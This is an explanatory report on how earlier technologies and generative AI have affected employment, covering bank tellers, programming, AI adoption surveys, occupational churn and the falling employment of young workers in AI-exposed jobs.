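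If these urban figures cover the same years, they imply a small fall in urban teller jobs. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people, while 143 branches with 13 tellers each employ 1,859. Banks would have needed 54 per cent more branches to keep the number of urban jobs the same. Nationally, Fortune (2026) describes the number of tellers as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. State and federal governments also relaxed their limits on where banks could open branches during this period, so the expansion can't be attributed to ATMs alone.

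Bessen reports that tellers' work also changed, with handling cash becoming less important and dealing with people more important. Banks wanted tellers to get to know customers, particularly small businesses, and sell them profitable services. According to the University of Michigan's account of the ATM, some evidence suggests that banks began hiring more tellers with college degrees, at higher wages.

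Economists and bloggers have repeated this story so often that David Oks calls it "a minor parable of the economics profession". Their accounts usually stop around 2010. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has since fallen by nearly 30 per cent, to a little over 340,000, and that job advertisements have dropped by almost two thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to fall by another 13 per cent, or 44,700 jobs, between 2025 and 2035.

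Oks blames the iPhone for the decline. Good evidence supports the general argument that online and mobile banking caused the decline and ATMs did not. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had already given this explanation in its projections for 2018 to 2028. An ATM does some of a branch's work and makes the branch cheaper to run, which gives the bank a reason to open another. A banking app lets customers deposit a cheque or transfer money without visiting a branch, and a branch with few visitors costs too much to run even if it has few tellers.

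Jiang, Yu and Zhang tested part of this argument using the spread of 3G mobile networks, which made banking by phone practical in some places before others. They found that banks' branch networks shrank as digital banking grew. According to their model, banks were responding mainly to younger borrowers, who preferred digital services, and the closures left older savers worse off.

Phones were probably not the only cause. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *The Decline of Bank Branching*, studied branch openings and closings between 2001 and 2023. Banks were more likely to close branches where customers readily moved their savings for better interest rates, because those deposits earned the bank less. These customers also tended to use digital banking more, so the two influences are hard to separate. The pandemic then accelerated the closures by pushing more people online. Both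 studies measured branches rather than teller jobs, but most tellers work in branches, so it is fairly safe to link the closures to a loss of teller jobs.

There is less evidence about what happened to the tellers themselves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects an average loss of fewer than 4,500 teller jobs a year, but still expects about 26,800 openings a year because so many people leave the job. Banks could therefore make most of the reduction by not replacing people who leave, which would protect current tellers but leave fewer openings for people looking for a first job. The Burning Glass Institute also finds that today's tellers struggle to move up into better jobs, so even those who stay may gain less than the relationship-building role suggested.

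### Making programming easier

Programmers have spent decades automating their own work. The first programmers wrote instructions for a particular machine. To calculate someone's wages, a programmer had to tell the computer where in its memory to find the hours worked, where to find the hourly rate, which circuit should multiply them and where to put the answer. Moving the program to a different type of computer could mean rewriting it.

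Compilers, which came into use in the 1950s, took over that translation. A programmer could write something close to an ordinary formula, and the compiler turned it into machine instructions. COBOL, a business language from around 1960, was closer to English. A programmer could write something like "multiply hours by rate giving pay", and its supporters hoped that managers could read the programs. Programmers no longer had to keep track of every memory location, but they still had to work out what should happen when an employee worked overtime, changed grade halfway through the month or had no recorded hours.

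Fourth-generation languages, which spread in the 1970s and 1980s, were meant to remove more of the programmer's remaining work. A COBOL programmer had to write out the steps for finding and adding up last month's sales, whereas the user of a fourth-generation language described the report they wanted and the software worked out the steps. Vendors hoped business staff would write their own reports without waiting for programmers. Many did write simple ones, and many more used spreadsheets, which let people with no programming training write formulas for a computer to carry out. Large systems that had to work together and survive years of changes still needed specialists.

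Computer-aided software engineering, or CASE, arrived in the 1980s with a similar promise for those larger systems. Developers drew diagrams of an organisation's data and procedures, and the tools checked them for consistency and generated some of the code. If the tools had worked as well as their most enthusiastic promoters expected, analysts' designs would have left very little for programmers to do. But a diagram detailed enough to produce a complete program has to include all the exceptions that make the program hard to write, so drawing it takes much of the same thought.

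Each of these tools reduced the labour needed for a given program, but growth in demand for programs more than offset the reduction. Computers became cheaper, so many more organisations bought them. Software that had been too expensive to write became worth writing, and once people depended on it, someone had to correct and extend it. New kinds of computing also brought tasks, such as maintaining websites and keeping out intruders, that were absent or minor when a payroll program ran overnight on one machine.

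Official counts since 2003 show that the combined number of programmers and developers was still growing long after CASE tools were introduced. This is evidence that making programming easier does not necessarily reduce the number of programmers, but the counts show little about what happened to individual programmers. A specialist in one manufacturer's machine instructions may have learned COBOL easily, or may have seen a hard-won skill lose its value while the occupation grew.

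### Whether the hard tasks or the easy ones go

Demand explains much about how many people these occupations employed, but not why pay and employment so often moved in opposite directions. If computers had only reduced demand for accounting clerks, both their numbers and their pay should have fallen. A boom in demand for inventory clerks should have raised their pay. Autor and Thompson explain this by arguing that automation also changes who can do the job.

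They define expertise as the ability to perform particular tasks. Their model places expert tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, and a worker with expertise *e* can do every task up to *e* and none above it. Each occupation combines tasks of different difficulty, including generic ones, such as greeting customers, that need no training. A worker must be able to do every task in the occupation that machines have not taken over.

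If an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6 and machines can do the expert tasks up to 0.4, the workers get more done and their pay rises, because people with expertise below 0.6 still can't do the job. If machines reach 0.6, only the generic tasks remain, so anyone can do the job and newcomers push its pay down. In this simple version, the same worker can benefit from automation for a long time and then suddenly lose the advantage. Autor and Thompson assume here that machines take over the easier tasks first, but their general model allows any order.

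In real occupations, removing the simpler tasks raises the average expertise of the remaining work, which tends to raise pay and reduce the number of people qualified to do it. Removing the expert tasks lets more people into the occupation and tends to lower pay. One technology can therefore raise barriers to some occupations while opening up others, as Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement*.

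The assumption that everyone does the whole bundle matters because in many offices a junior clerk might record transactions all day while a senior clerk deals with the discrepancies. When software takes over the recording, the senior clerk's job doesn't become harder to qualify for, but the junior clerk's job disappears, along with a way of learning the trade.

To test the rule, Autor and Thompson estimated how much expertise each task required by scoring the words in official job descriptions. They treated a word as a sign of expertise if it was rare in ordinary English and appeared mainly in one field. They then matched descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. The method may overrate easy tasks that have technical names, but the scores did predict which occupations paid more.

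The results for 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018 fit the rule. In occupations that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones, pay rose relative to other occupations and employment fell. The reverse happened in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained simple ones. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, while those that lost tasks shrank, but their pay did not fall.

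Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in employment. If clerks become more productive, employers with a limited amount of bookkeeping will need fewer of them, even if plenty of people are qualified. They exclude this from their model by assuming that demand for each occupation's output is highly responsive to price, which is a strong assumption for bookkeeping. The figures for accounting clerks are also part of the data behind the rule, so they illustrate it but are not independent evidence for it.

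Telephone operators offer a better test, because the evidence comes from a different study and an earlier period. Dialling removed the simplest task, and the work that remained needed more experience. As the rule predicts, it became harder for young women to become operators, and the workforce grew older. Whether pay rose for the remaining operators is unknown, since the census did not record wages until 1940. The rule also applies only to the occupation, not to the operators who had to leave it, many of whom ended up in worse-paid work.

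What Autor and Thompson's rule predicts for bank tellers depends on which of their tasks count as expert. If counting cash accurately was the simple part of the job and advising small businesses the hard part, the ATM should have raised pay and restricted entry. Reports of better-paid, college-educated tellers are consistent with that. So is the flat headcount up to 2010, because the rule concerns an occupation's size relative to the rest of the economy, and total US employment grew considerably over those thirty years. But Autor and Thompson's own example of a generic task is greeting customers, and if most of the remaining work was closer to that than to advising, the rule predicts lower pay and easier entry. The job still typically requires only a high school diploma and some training at work, with median pay of $43,030 in May 2025, so entry cannot have narrowed very far. The fall in teller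 numbers since 2010 is easier to explain by the amount of work than by its difficulty, because customers who bank by phone bring fewer tasks of any kind to the counter.

Programming fits only half of the rule. Programmers once needed expert knowledge of how to instruct a particular machine, and compilers made much of it unnecessary. More people could then learn to program, and employment grew, as the rule predicts. But programming remained well paid, probably because it kept gaining tasks, many of them difficult, as databases, networks and security became part of the work. Autor and Thompson found that occupations that gain tasks tend to grow and pay more, and in programming this seems to have outweighed the effect of easier entry on pay.

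## Is AI spreading, and changing the job market, faster than earlier technologies did?

Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, and far faster than mechanical telephone switching. Mechanical switching reached the last of AT&T's telephones in 1978, about sixty years after the company's engineers began recommending it. AI's effect on the job market is harder to compare, because people can start using a technology long before employers reorganise work around it.

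### How many people use it, and how often

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI since 2024. They compare its adoption with that of older technologies by counting the years since the first mass-market product of each kind. On this count, 20 per cent of people had adopted the personal computer after three years, the earliest point the researchers could measure, and 20 per cent had adopted the internet after two (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Nearly 40 per cent had adopted generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT launched. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) puts the figure at 54.6 per cent a year later, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts it at 62 per cent in May 2026.

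The latest version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the main study by Bick, Blandin and Deming, concludes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer at work, and that its lead is wider in overall use. An earlier version had found adoption at work to be only "as fast as" the personal computer's. Between the two versions, the estimated share of employed people who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 23 to 27 per cent. This small rise was apparently enough to change the conclusion about work, so that conclusion is less certain than the one about overall use.

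Generative AI had advantages that the personal computer lacked. According to the Brookings article, nobody has to buy an expensive machine or install cables to use a chatbot, and many people pay nothing. Users already have a computer or phone and an internet connection, so AI has spread quickly partly because these slower technologies were already in place. Its measured speed also depends on the launch date chosen. Programmers could buy AI coding assistants before ChatGPT existed, and counting from then would make generative AI's spread look somewhat slower, though a year or two would probably not erase its lead.

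These surveys mostly count anyone who uses the technology at all. Gallup, the polling company, asks employees how often they use AI in their jobs, and the answers for August 2026 in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* divide American employees roughly as follows:

| Use of AI at work, August 2026 | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| Daily | 16% |
| A few times a week, but not daily | 16% |
| A few times a year or more, but less than a few times a week | 21% |
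| Less often or never | 47% |

About 53 per cent of employees use AI at work, including those who use it only a few times a year, and 16 per cent use it daily. A year earlier, the figures were 45 and 10 per cent, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Daily use therefore grew faster than total use, by 60 per cent compared with 18 per cent, though from a low base. Daily use also varies by industry, from 44 per cent in technology, 29 per cent in finance and 24 per cent in professional services to no more than 17 per cent in any other industry that Gallup tracks.

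Bick and his co-authors find the same gap. They ask employed people "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", without specifying a time period (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 41 per cent said yes in November 2025, but only 12 per cent had used it every day in the previous week.

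AI use is lower still when measured by working hours. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimates that in late 2024 people were using generative AI during 1 to 7 per cent of all working hours, and saving time equal to 1.4 per cent of them. That saving averages 34 minutes per worker over a 40-hour week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. The share of occupations where at least half of workers use it is only 40 per cent, and the share of job tasks for which at least half use it is below 3 per cent.

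Hours of use would also be a better basis for comparing AI with the personal computer. A typist whose employer replaced her typewriter with a word processor used the new machine all day from the first week. If 20 per cent of workers use each of two technologies, but one is used for six hours a day and the other for twenty minutes, their effects on work will be very different.

### How many firms use it, and how cloud computing compares

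AI use is much lower among firms than among workers. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0 per cent of American business establishments were using AI in late 2026, according to the US Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey. That was 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier.

One reason for the gap is that most firms are tiny. If nine firms have 5 employees each, a tenth has 500, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10 per cent of the firms use it, but 92 per cent of the employees work at a firm that does. Some of those employees may not use it themselves. In the real economy, Allen notes, firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 per cent of all firms but employ 56 per cent of workers. These firms are also the most likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated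 from Census Bureau data that nearly 41 per cent of them were using it by October 2026, compared with between 21 and 24 per cent in each size group below 50 employees.

Around the end of 2025, four ways of measuring AI use in the United States gave these results:

| Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms (Census Bureau) | Firms using AI | 18% |
| Firms (Census Bureau) | The same answers, weighted by employment | 32% |
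| Workers (Bick and co-authors' survey) | Workers using generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Executives (Atlanta Fed survey) | Workers at firms that use AI | 78% |

The weighted Census figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by researchers at the Bureau, and the other three come from Allen. Weighting by employment raises the Census result by 14 points but leaves a gap of 46 points between it and the executives' survey. Much of that gap must come from the questions and the people answering them, although Allen thinks that differences in which firms a survey reaches and how it weights them explain most of the variation. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks, and Allen suggests that its respondents may think only substantial use counts, while senior leaders may feel pressure to say that their company has embraced AI.

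The Census figures are also hard to compare over time because the survey question has changed. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the early figures. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent of firms said they had used AI to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 per cent did. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 per cent. Willison discovered that from 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the questionnaire. The 25 per cent reported in December probably includes answers to the new wording. Adoption has clearly risen within each version of the question, but comparing 3.7 per cent directly with 25 per cent would exaggerate the growth.

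The best comparison between AI and cloud computing comes from Europe, where the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, surveys businesses about both. The share of EU businesses paying for cloud services rose from 17.8 per cent in 2014 to 52.7 per cent in 2025, or about three percentage points a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade*. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that the share using AI rose seven points in one year, from 13 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2025. If AI use kept growing at that pace, it would rise as much in about five years as cloud use did in eleven.

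One year's growth is weak evidence for such a projection. Eurostat's definition of AI includes older kinds of software as well as generative AI, so its 20 per cent figure does not represent three years of growth from zero. Cloud computing had also been spreading for some years by 2014. Both technologies are most common among large businesses, 85 per cent of which buy cloud services and 55 per cent of which use AI.

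Cloud adoption figures also combine light and heavy use, counting a business that rents only its email the same as one that has closed its server room. Of the European businesses that buy cloud services, 85 per cent use them for email and 72 per cent for office software. The British university that still ran two data centres in 2021 would have counted as an adopter from 2010, when it began moving to the cloud.

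### Why productivity may fall before it rises

Some economists expect this delay between buying a technology and benefiting from it, and call it the productivity J-curve. Deming and colleagues take the idea from Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. General-purpose technologies have uses across the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. They pay off only after firms have also invested in redesigning procedures, retraining staff and, often, changing what they sell.

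Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a month. It adopts a new technology, and 10 of its staff spend a year solely on redesigning procedures, tidying up data and training colleagues. Monthly output falls to 90 units, so output per worker falls by 10 per cent. When they return to production, the firm makes 120 units a month. On a graph, output per worker dips and then climbs well above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. The dip is partly due to how output is measured. The 10 people were producing a better way of working, which is valuable, but national statistics are much more likely to count a new machine as investment than a new procedure.

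Electricity shows how long the dip can last. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, yet twenty years later only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and in the early 1920s manufacturers had electrified only half of their factory capacity. Steam-powered factories had to crowd their machines around a heavy central driveshaft. Electric motors let owners spread the machines along a production line, but they had to rearrange the factory to do it. Computers showed a similar lag. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

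The J-curve is a weak argument on its own, because a technology that never pays off has equally disappointing figures in its early years. Deming and colleagues therefore list the signs they would expect if AI were following the curve: rising investment, productivity that lags and then accelerates in industries exposed to AI, and large, steady falls in the share of workers in exposed jobs.

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, by similar amounts in Europe and the United States, though it doesn't claim that AI was the cause. But when *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, nine in ten reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The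 executives who used AI themselves averaged only an hour and a half a week.

Few workplaces seem to have reorganised around AI. In May 2026, 65 per cent of employees at organisations that had introduced AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. If job losses follow reorganisation, as they did when telephone exchanges converted to automatic switching, a calm job market now is weak evidence of what will happen later.

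### Measuring change in the mix of jobs

Economists compare the pace of change in different periods by looking at the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each occupation. The dissimilarity index summarises how far that mix has moved between two dates:

dissimilarity index = ½ × the sum of the absolute changes in every occupation's share

An absolute change ignores the direction, so a fall of ten points and a rise of ten points both count as ten. In an economy with only three occupations, the calculation might look like this:

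| Occupation | Share at the start | Share at the end | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Developers | 20% | 26% | 6 points |
| Carers | 30% | 34% | 4 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 20 points |

Half of 20 is 10, so the index is 10 per cent. Halving corrects for double counting, since every point that clerks lose is also counted as a gain in another occupation. The index is the smallest share of workers who would have to change occupation to turn the old mix into the new one. The mix could have shifted without anyone changing occupation, because older clerks could have retired while school leavers became carers.

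The index is often used in debates about job losses, but it does not measure losses spread evenly across occupations. If every occupation in the table lost a fifth of its jobs, each one's share would stay the same and the index would be zero. It therefore has to be read alongside figures for total employment and unemployment.

Deming and colleagues applied a measure closely related to this index, which they call "churn", to American census and survey data from 1880 to 2024. They sorted workers into about 20 broad groups and added up the absolute changes in the groups' shares. They did not halve the total, so churn is twice the dissimilarity index. By this measure, the labour market changed less in the computer age than when tractors were spreading, and it changed less from 1990 to 2017 than in any earlier period they measured.

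The most turbulent years were 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transport's fell from 15 to 8 per cent as cars and lorries replaced railways. Clerical and professional work grew quickly. The last two decades of the nineteenth century also brought more change than any decade of the digital era. That comparison is slightly unfair, because a census is missing and the researchers had to treat the twenty years as one period. But churn also misses some of the disruption, since leaving a farm usually meant leaving home as well.

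Personal computers, the internet and the early years of cloud computing all spread through American offices during decades when the broad mix of jobs changed relatively little. They did reduce the share of clerical jobs. Secretaries, typists and similar staff fell from 5.8 per cent of all jobs in 1990 to 2.2 per cent in 2024, and billing and other back-office clerks fell from 2 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Their combined share fell by 4.5 points in 34 years, or about 1.3 points a decade. The computer's effect looks small mainly because the earlier decline in farming was so large, at about 4 points a decade for ninety years.

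Churn rose sharply after 2019. From 2010 to 2019, it was lower than in almost any decade since the 1880s. From 2010 to 2022, it was higher than in any period since the 1970s, and from 2010 to 2024 it was slightly higher still. Part of the increase comes from measuring over longer periods, because the mix of jobs has more time to change in twelve or fourteen years than in nine. The 2024 figure also comes from a different survey. But a few extra years could hardly have raised churn this much unless the mix changed a lot after 2019.

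Generative AI cannot explain most of that rise, because ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of 2022. The pandemic and online shopping are obvious possible causes. Retail sales jobs fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, while the economy added more than 19 million jobs overall. Deming and colleagues attribute part of the retail decline to an older form of AI, which online retailers use to set prices, recommend products and predict what their warehouses will need. Over the same decade, the number of stockers and order fillers rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million. Science, engineering and computing jobs also grew, from 6.5 per cent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 per cent in 2024.

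### The first years after ChatGPT

In a Brookings article, Martha Gimbel and her co-authors made the most direct comparison between AI and earlier computing technologies. They measured how much the mix of occupations in the United States changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, up to the summer of 2025, and compared this with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix changed only marginally faster in the ChatGPT period, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT existed.

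They also checked whether workers were leaving the occupations in which ChatGPT could save the most time. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure had hardly changed. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed occupations had not grown either, whereas one would expect it to grow if AI were putting people out of work.

This result is more striking because, by the end of those 33 months from launch, a much larger share of Americans were using generative AI than had used personal computers at the same stage. If job changes followed directly from the number of users, AI should have shifted the mix of jobs much further. Either each user was changing less about their work, which the figures on hours support, or employment takes years to change however fast people adopt a technology.

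Few employers report that AI has changed how many people they employ. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the round that ended in February 2026, 2.3 per cent reported an increase, 2.0 per cent a decrease and 95.7 per cent no change, according to Tabarrok. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, although far fewer firms were using AI then.

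How firms use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report falling employment if they had spread AI across many business functions or invested in changing their operations to use it. After allowing for those two factors, they found no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for their own tasks. This is a correlation, and a firm in trouble might both cut staff and try AI everywhere. But it fits the J-curve and a warning from Gimbel and colleagues, who think companies rebuilding whole workflows pose a greater risk than staff consulting chatbots. They note that 77 per cent of the tasks that businesses ran by connecting their own software to Anthropic's model Claude were automation, whereas about half of the Claude chatbot's use was augmentation.

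### Jobs that employers never filled

In November 2026, economists were arguing less about layoffs than about hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report in which the Burning Glass Institute and the organisation RAISE US calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that "the missing workers aren't being laid off", because employers had not hired them in the first place.

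Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, calls this kind of job market "low-hire, low-fire". Layoff counts are a poor guide to it. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies publicly blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or roughly 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg notes that this total leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway but found convenient to blame on AI. The monthly numbers also vary too much to reflect the technology alone. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 planned cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, although AI had not become less capable in between.

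AI probably accounts for a minority of the 1.5 million missing jobs. Goldman Sachs estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month, after allowing for gains. Even if it had done so every month since ChatGPT's launch, the total would be about 530,000, or roughly a third of the shortfall. The timing also points to other causes. White-collar employment began falling in the spring of 2023, and even that September fewer than 4 per cent of firms were using AI to produce anything. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of a hiring spree during the pandemic. The size of the shortfall also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020.

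Comparisons between industries give mixed results. Goldman Sachs finds that, outside manufacturing, industries where firms use more AI have slower payroll growth and higher unemployment. Bick and colleagues, writing earlier in 2026, found no clear relationship between an industry's use of AI and changes in its employment. Goldman Sachs has more recent data, but technology companies, which use AI most, also hired heavily during the pandemic, so some of the weakness would probably have appeared without AI.

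AI has also created jobs, mostly on building sites. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off copywriter is unlikely to get one, but they make it uncertain whether AI has so far raised or lowered total employment. The wider job market was weak by the end of the year, with total payrolls falling by 6,000 in November.

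### What a stable mix can conceal

Critics of these studies say the occupational mix is too crude a measure because it doesn't capture changes within occupations, and large losses in small groups barely affect it. Both points are correct, but one weakens the comparison more than the other.

Autor, Levy and Murnane found that computers also changed the tasks within occupations. Comparing occupational mixes therefore understates the effects of both computers and AI, and would mislead only if an unusually large share of AI's effects occurred within occupations. That may be the case, but surveys so far suggest modest changes even among people who use AI often. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching for information and writing, while most notice no difference in how much they collaborate or how much mental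 effort their work takes.

The way statisticians group occupations can also hide a change or create the appearance of one. An index that treats programmers and software developers as separate occupations would show a large change if employers merely changed many people's job titles. Broad groups like those Deming and colleagues used avoid that mistake, but the resulting figures don't show when a programmer has to retrain for a different computing job.

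The objection about small groups is more serious. Telephone operators were about 2 per cent of working women in 1920, so losing half of those jobs to machines overnight would have raised the dissimilarity index for working women by only about one percentage point, and the index for all workers by less. Anyone studying only the national mix of jobs would have missed the heavy losses in the cities that converted to dialling.

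Gimbel and her co-authors accept this, writing that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would detect a burning house. Their results rule out the sort of sudden, economy-wide displacement that Amodei warned about in 2025, at least up to that summer. But they are compatible with heavy job losses among translators or illustrators, and with the evidence that AI is making it harder for people at the start of their careers to find work.

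## Who loses ground, newcomers or experienced workers?

A new technology can hurt newcomers by removing entry-level jobs and experienced workers by making their knowledge less useful. Mechanical switching did both to telephone operators. Evidence on individual earnings suggests that, across earlier technologies, experience gave workers little protection and was sometimes a disadvantage. Payroll data since the launch of ChatGPT suggest the opposite, with workers in their early twenties falling behind and older ones holding steady.

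### When experience loses its value

Some experience, such as knowing how to calm an angry customer, is useful in any job, but other experience is tied to one technology. Suppose an administrator has spent fifteen years learning the faults of one kind of email server. She can fix in ten minutes what takes a beginner a day, so her employer pays her more. When the employer moves its email to the cloud, both have to learn a new system. Her knowledge of the old server is now worth very little, while the beginner has lost almost nothing. The French IT manager who wondered whether ten years of work was now useless was worried about this kind of loss.

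Economists call this kind of skill vintage-specific human capital, because it belongs to one generation of a technology. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, looked for its effects in American earnings records. They identified "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. Then they used GPT-4 to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and nonroutine, and measured how closely each patent's text matched those tasks. They classed a patent as labour-saving for an occupation if it resembled the routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting if it resembled the nonroutine ones. Jeff Bezos's patent for one-click buying, for example, was closest to the routine tasks of order clerks, who processed orders that arrived by post or telephone.

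Using tax data, Kogan and colleagues followed individual workers for up to ten years, even if they changed employer or stopped working. Labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of exposed workers of all ages and pay levels. Labour-augmenting technology increased employment and the total wage bill. It raised the earnings of new entrants but lowered those of people already in the occupation, mainly white-collar, older and higher-paid workers. About three quarters of the best-paid workers' earnings losses came from a greater risk of losing their job, which the researchers defined as leaving the firm and then having unusually poor earnings growth.

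An occupation can therefore grow while many of the people who were in it at the start end up worse off. Kogan and colleagues explain this with a model, which in simplified form gives the effect of a labour-augmenting technology on an existing worker's earnings:

change in earnings = exposure × [D − β − ω × (own skill − average skill)]

D is the gain from higher demand for the work, β is the skill that the average worker loses when the technology changes, and ω measures how much more the most skilled lose. For a worker of average skill, the last term is zero. The further someone is above the average, the more they lose, because learning the new technology brings their skill closer to everyone else's. Someone who was bad at the old technology may gain. *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) had already attributed losses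 among the highest-paid workers to skills becoming obsolete.

Older workers can also find it hard to move into the jobs a technology creates. Beraja, Pandalai-Nayar and a co-author at the University of Chicago argue that this depends on how much the new skills differ from those used elsewhere in the economy. When the skills are more specialised, fewer existing workers switch to the new jobs, and the change is slower because it depends more on young people entering the labour market.

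Kogan and colleagues also used their model to forecast that, over five years, AI would reduce earnings growth by 4.0 per cent for the average worker. Higher demand would add 5.0 per cent, but automation would subtract 2.7 per cent and the falling value of existing skills would subtract 6.2 per cent. In computing and mathematical occupations, the loss from existing skills would be 7.3 per cent. The forecast assumes that every industry adopts AI equally, and it leaves out the benefits that workers get when their whole industry becomes more productive. If it is right that the largest loss comes from existing skills losing value, experienced workers should be among the main losers.

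### The 19 per cent gap

The largest study of AI's effects by age has found little sign of that so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They rank occupations by AI exposure, divide them into fifths, and track employment in each fifth by age.

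Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. If both groups had started with 100 workers, the exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110. Since 89 is 19 per cent less than 110, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace. Only about half of that gap is jobs lost since 2022, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

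Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 per cent over the same period. A narrower comparison, between the most and least exposed fifths at firms that ADP has served since 2018, shows how the gap shrinks with age:

| Age | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed | The same, allowing for the share of college graduates in each occupation |
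|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points | −9.1 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 points | −4.5 points |
| 31–34 | −1.4 points | −1.5 points |
| 35–40 | +0.1 points | +1.3 points |
| 41–49 | +3.1 points | 0.0 points |
| 50 and over | −0.9 points | −2.9 points |

In the middle column, only the figure for the youngest workers is too large to be put down to chance.

The gap has grown since the researchers first reported it in August 2025, but by less than the figures in successive versions of the paper suggest. Those figures were 13, 16 and 19 per cent, and the first two came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the simpler measure they now use would have given 15 per cent in July 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), citing the project's online dashboard, reports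 in *‘It’s not going away’* that in April 2026 employment of the youngest workers in highly exposed occupations was falling by 3.8 per cent a year. Workers aged 31 to 34 had also begun to lose ground, while those aged 35 to 40 had not.

Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and that likelihood has fallen at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations to estimate how much AI use in each occupation automates work and how much augments it. Employment fell more among workers aged 22 to 25 where automation was common, and grew slightly faster among those aged 41 to 49 where AI augmented people's work.

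Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these differences reflect two kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as accounting rules or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge, such as knowing which client will object to a figure and why, comes from practice and from working with experienced colleagues. AI models learn largely from text, so they are good at tasks that need codified knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has. Young workers' employment did grow more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, but the pattern is no longer statistically clear once the researchers allow for education, because those occupations tend to employ graduates.

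### Graduates and junior hires

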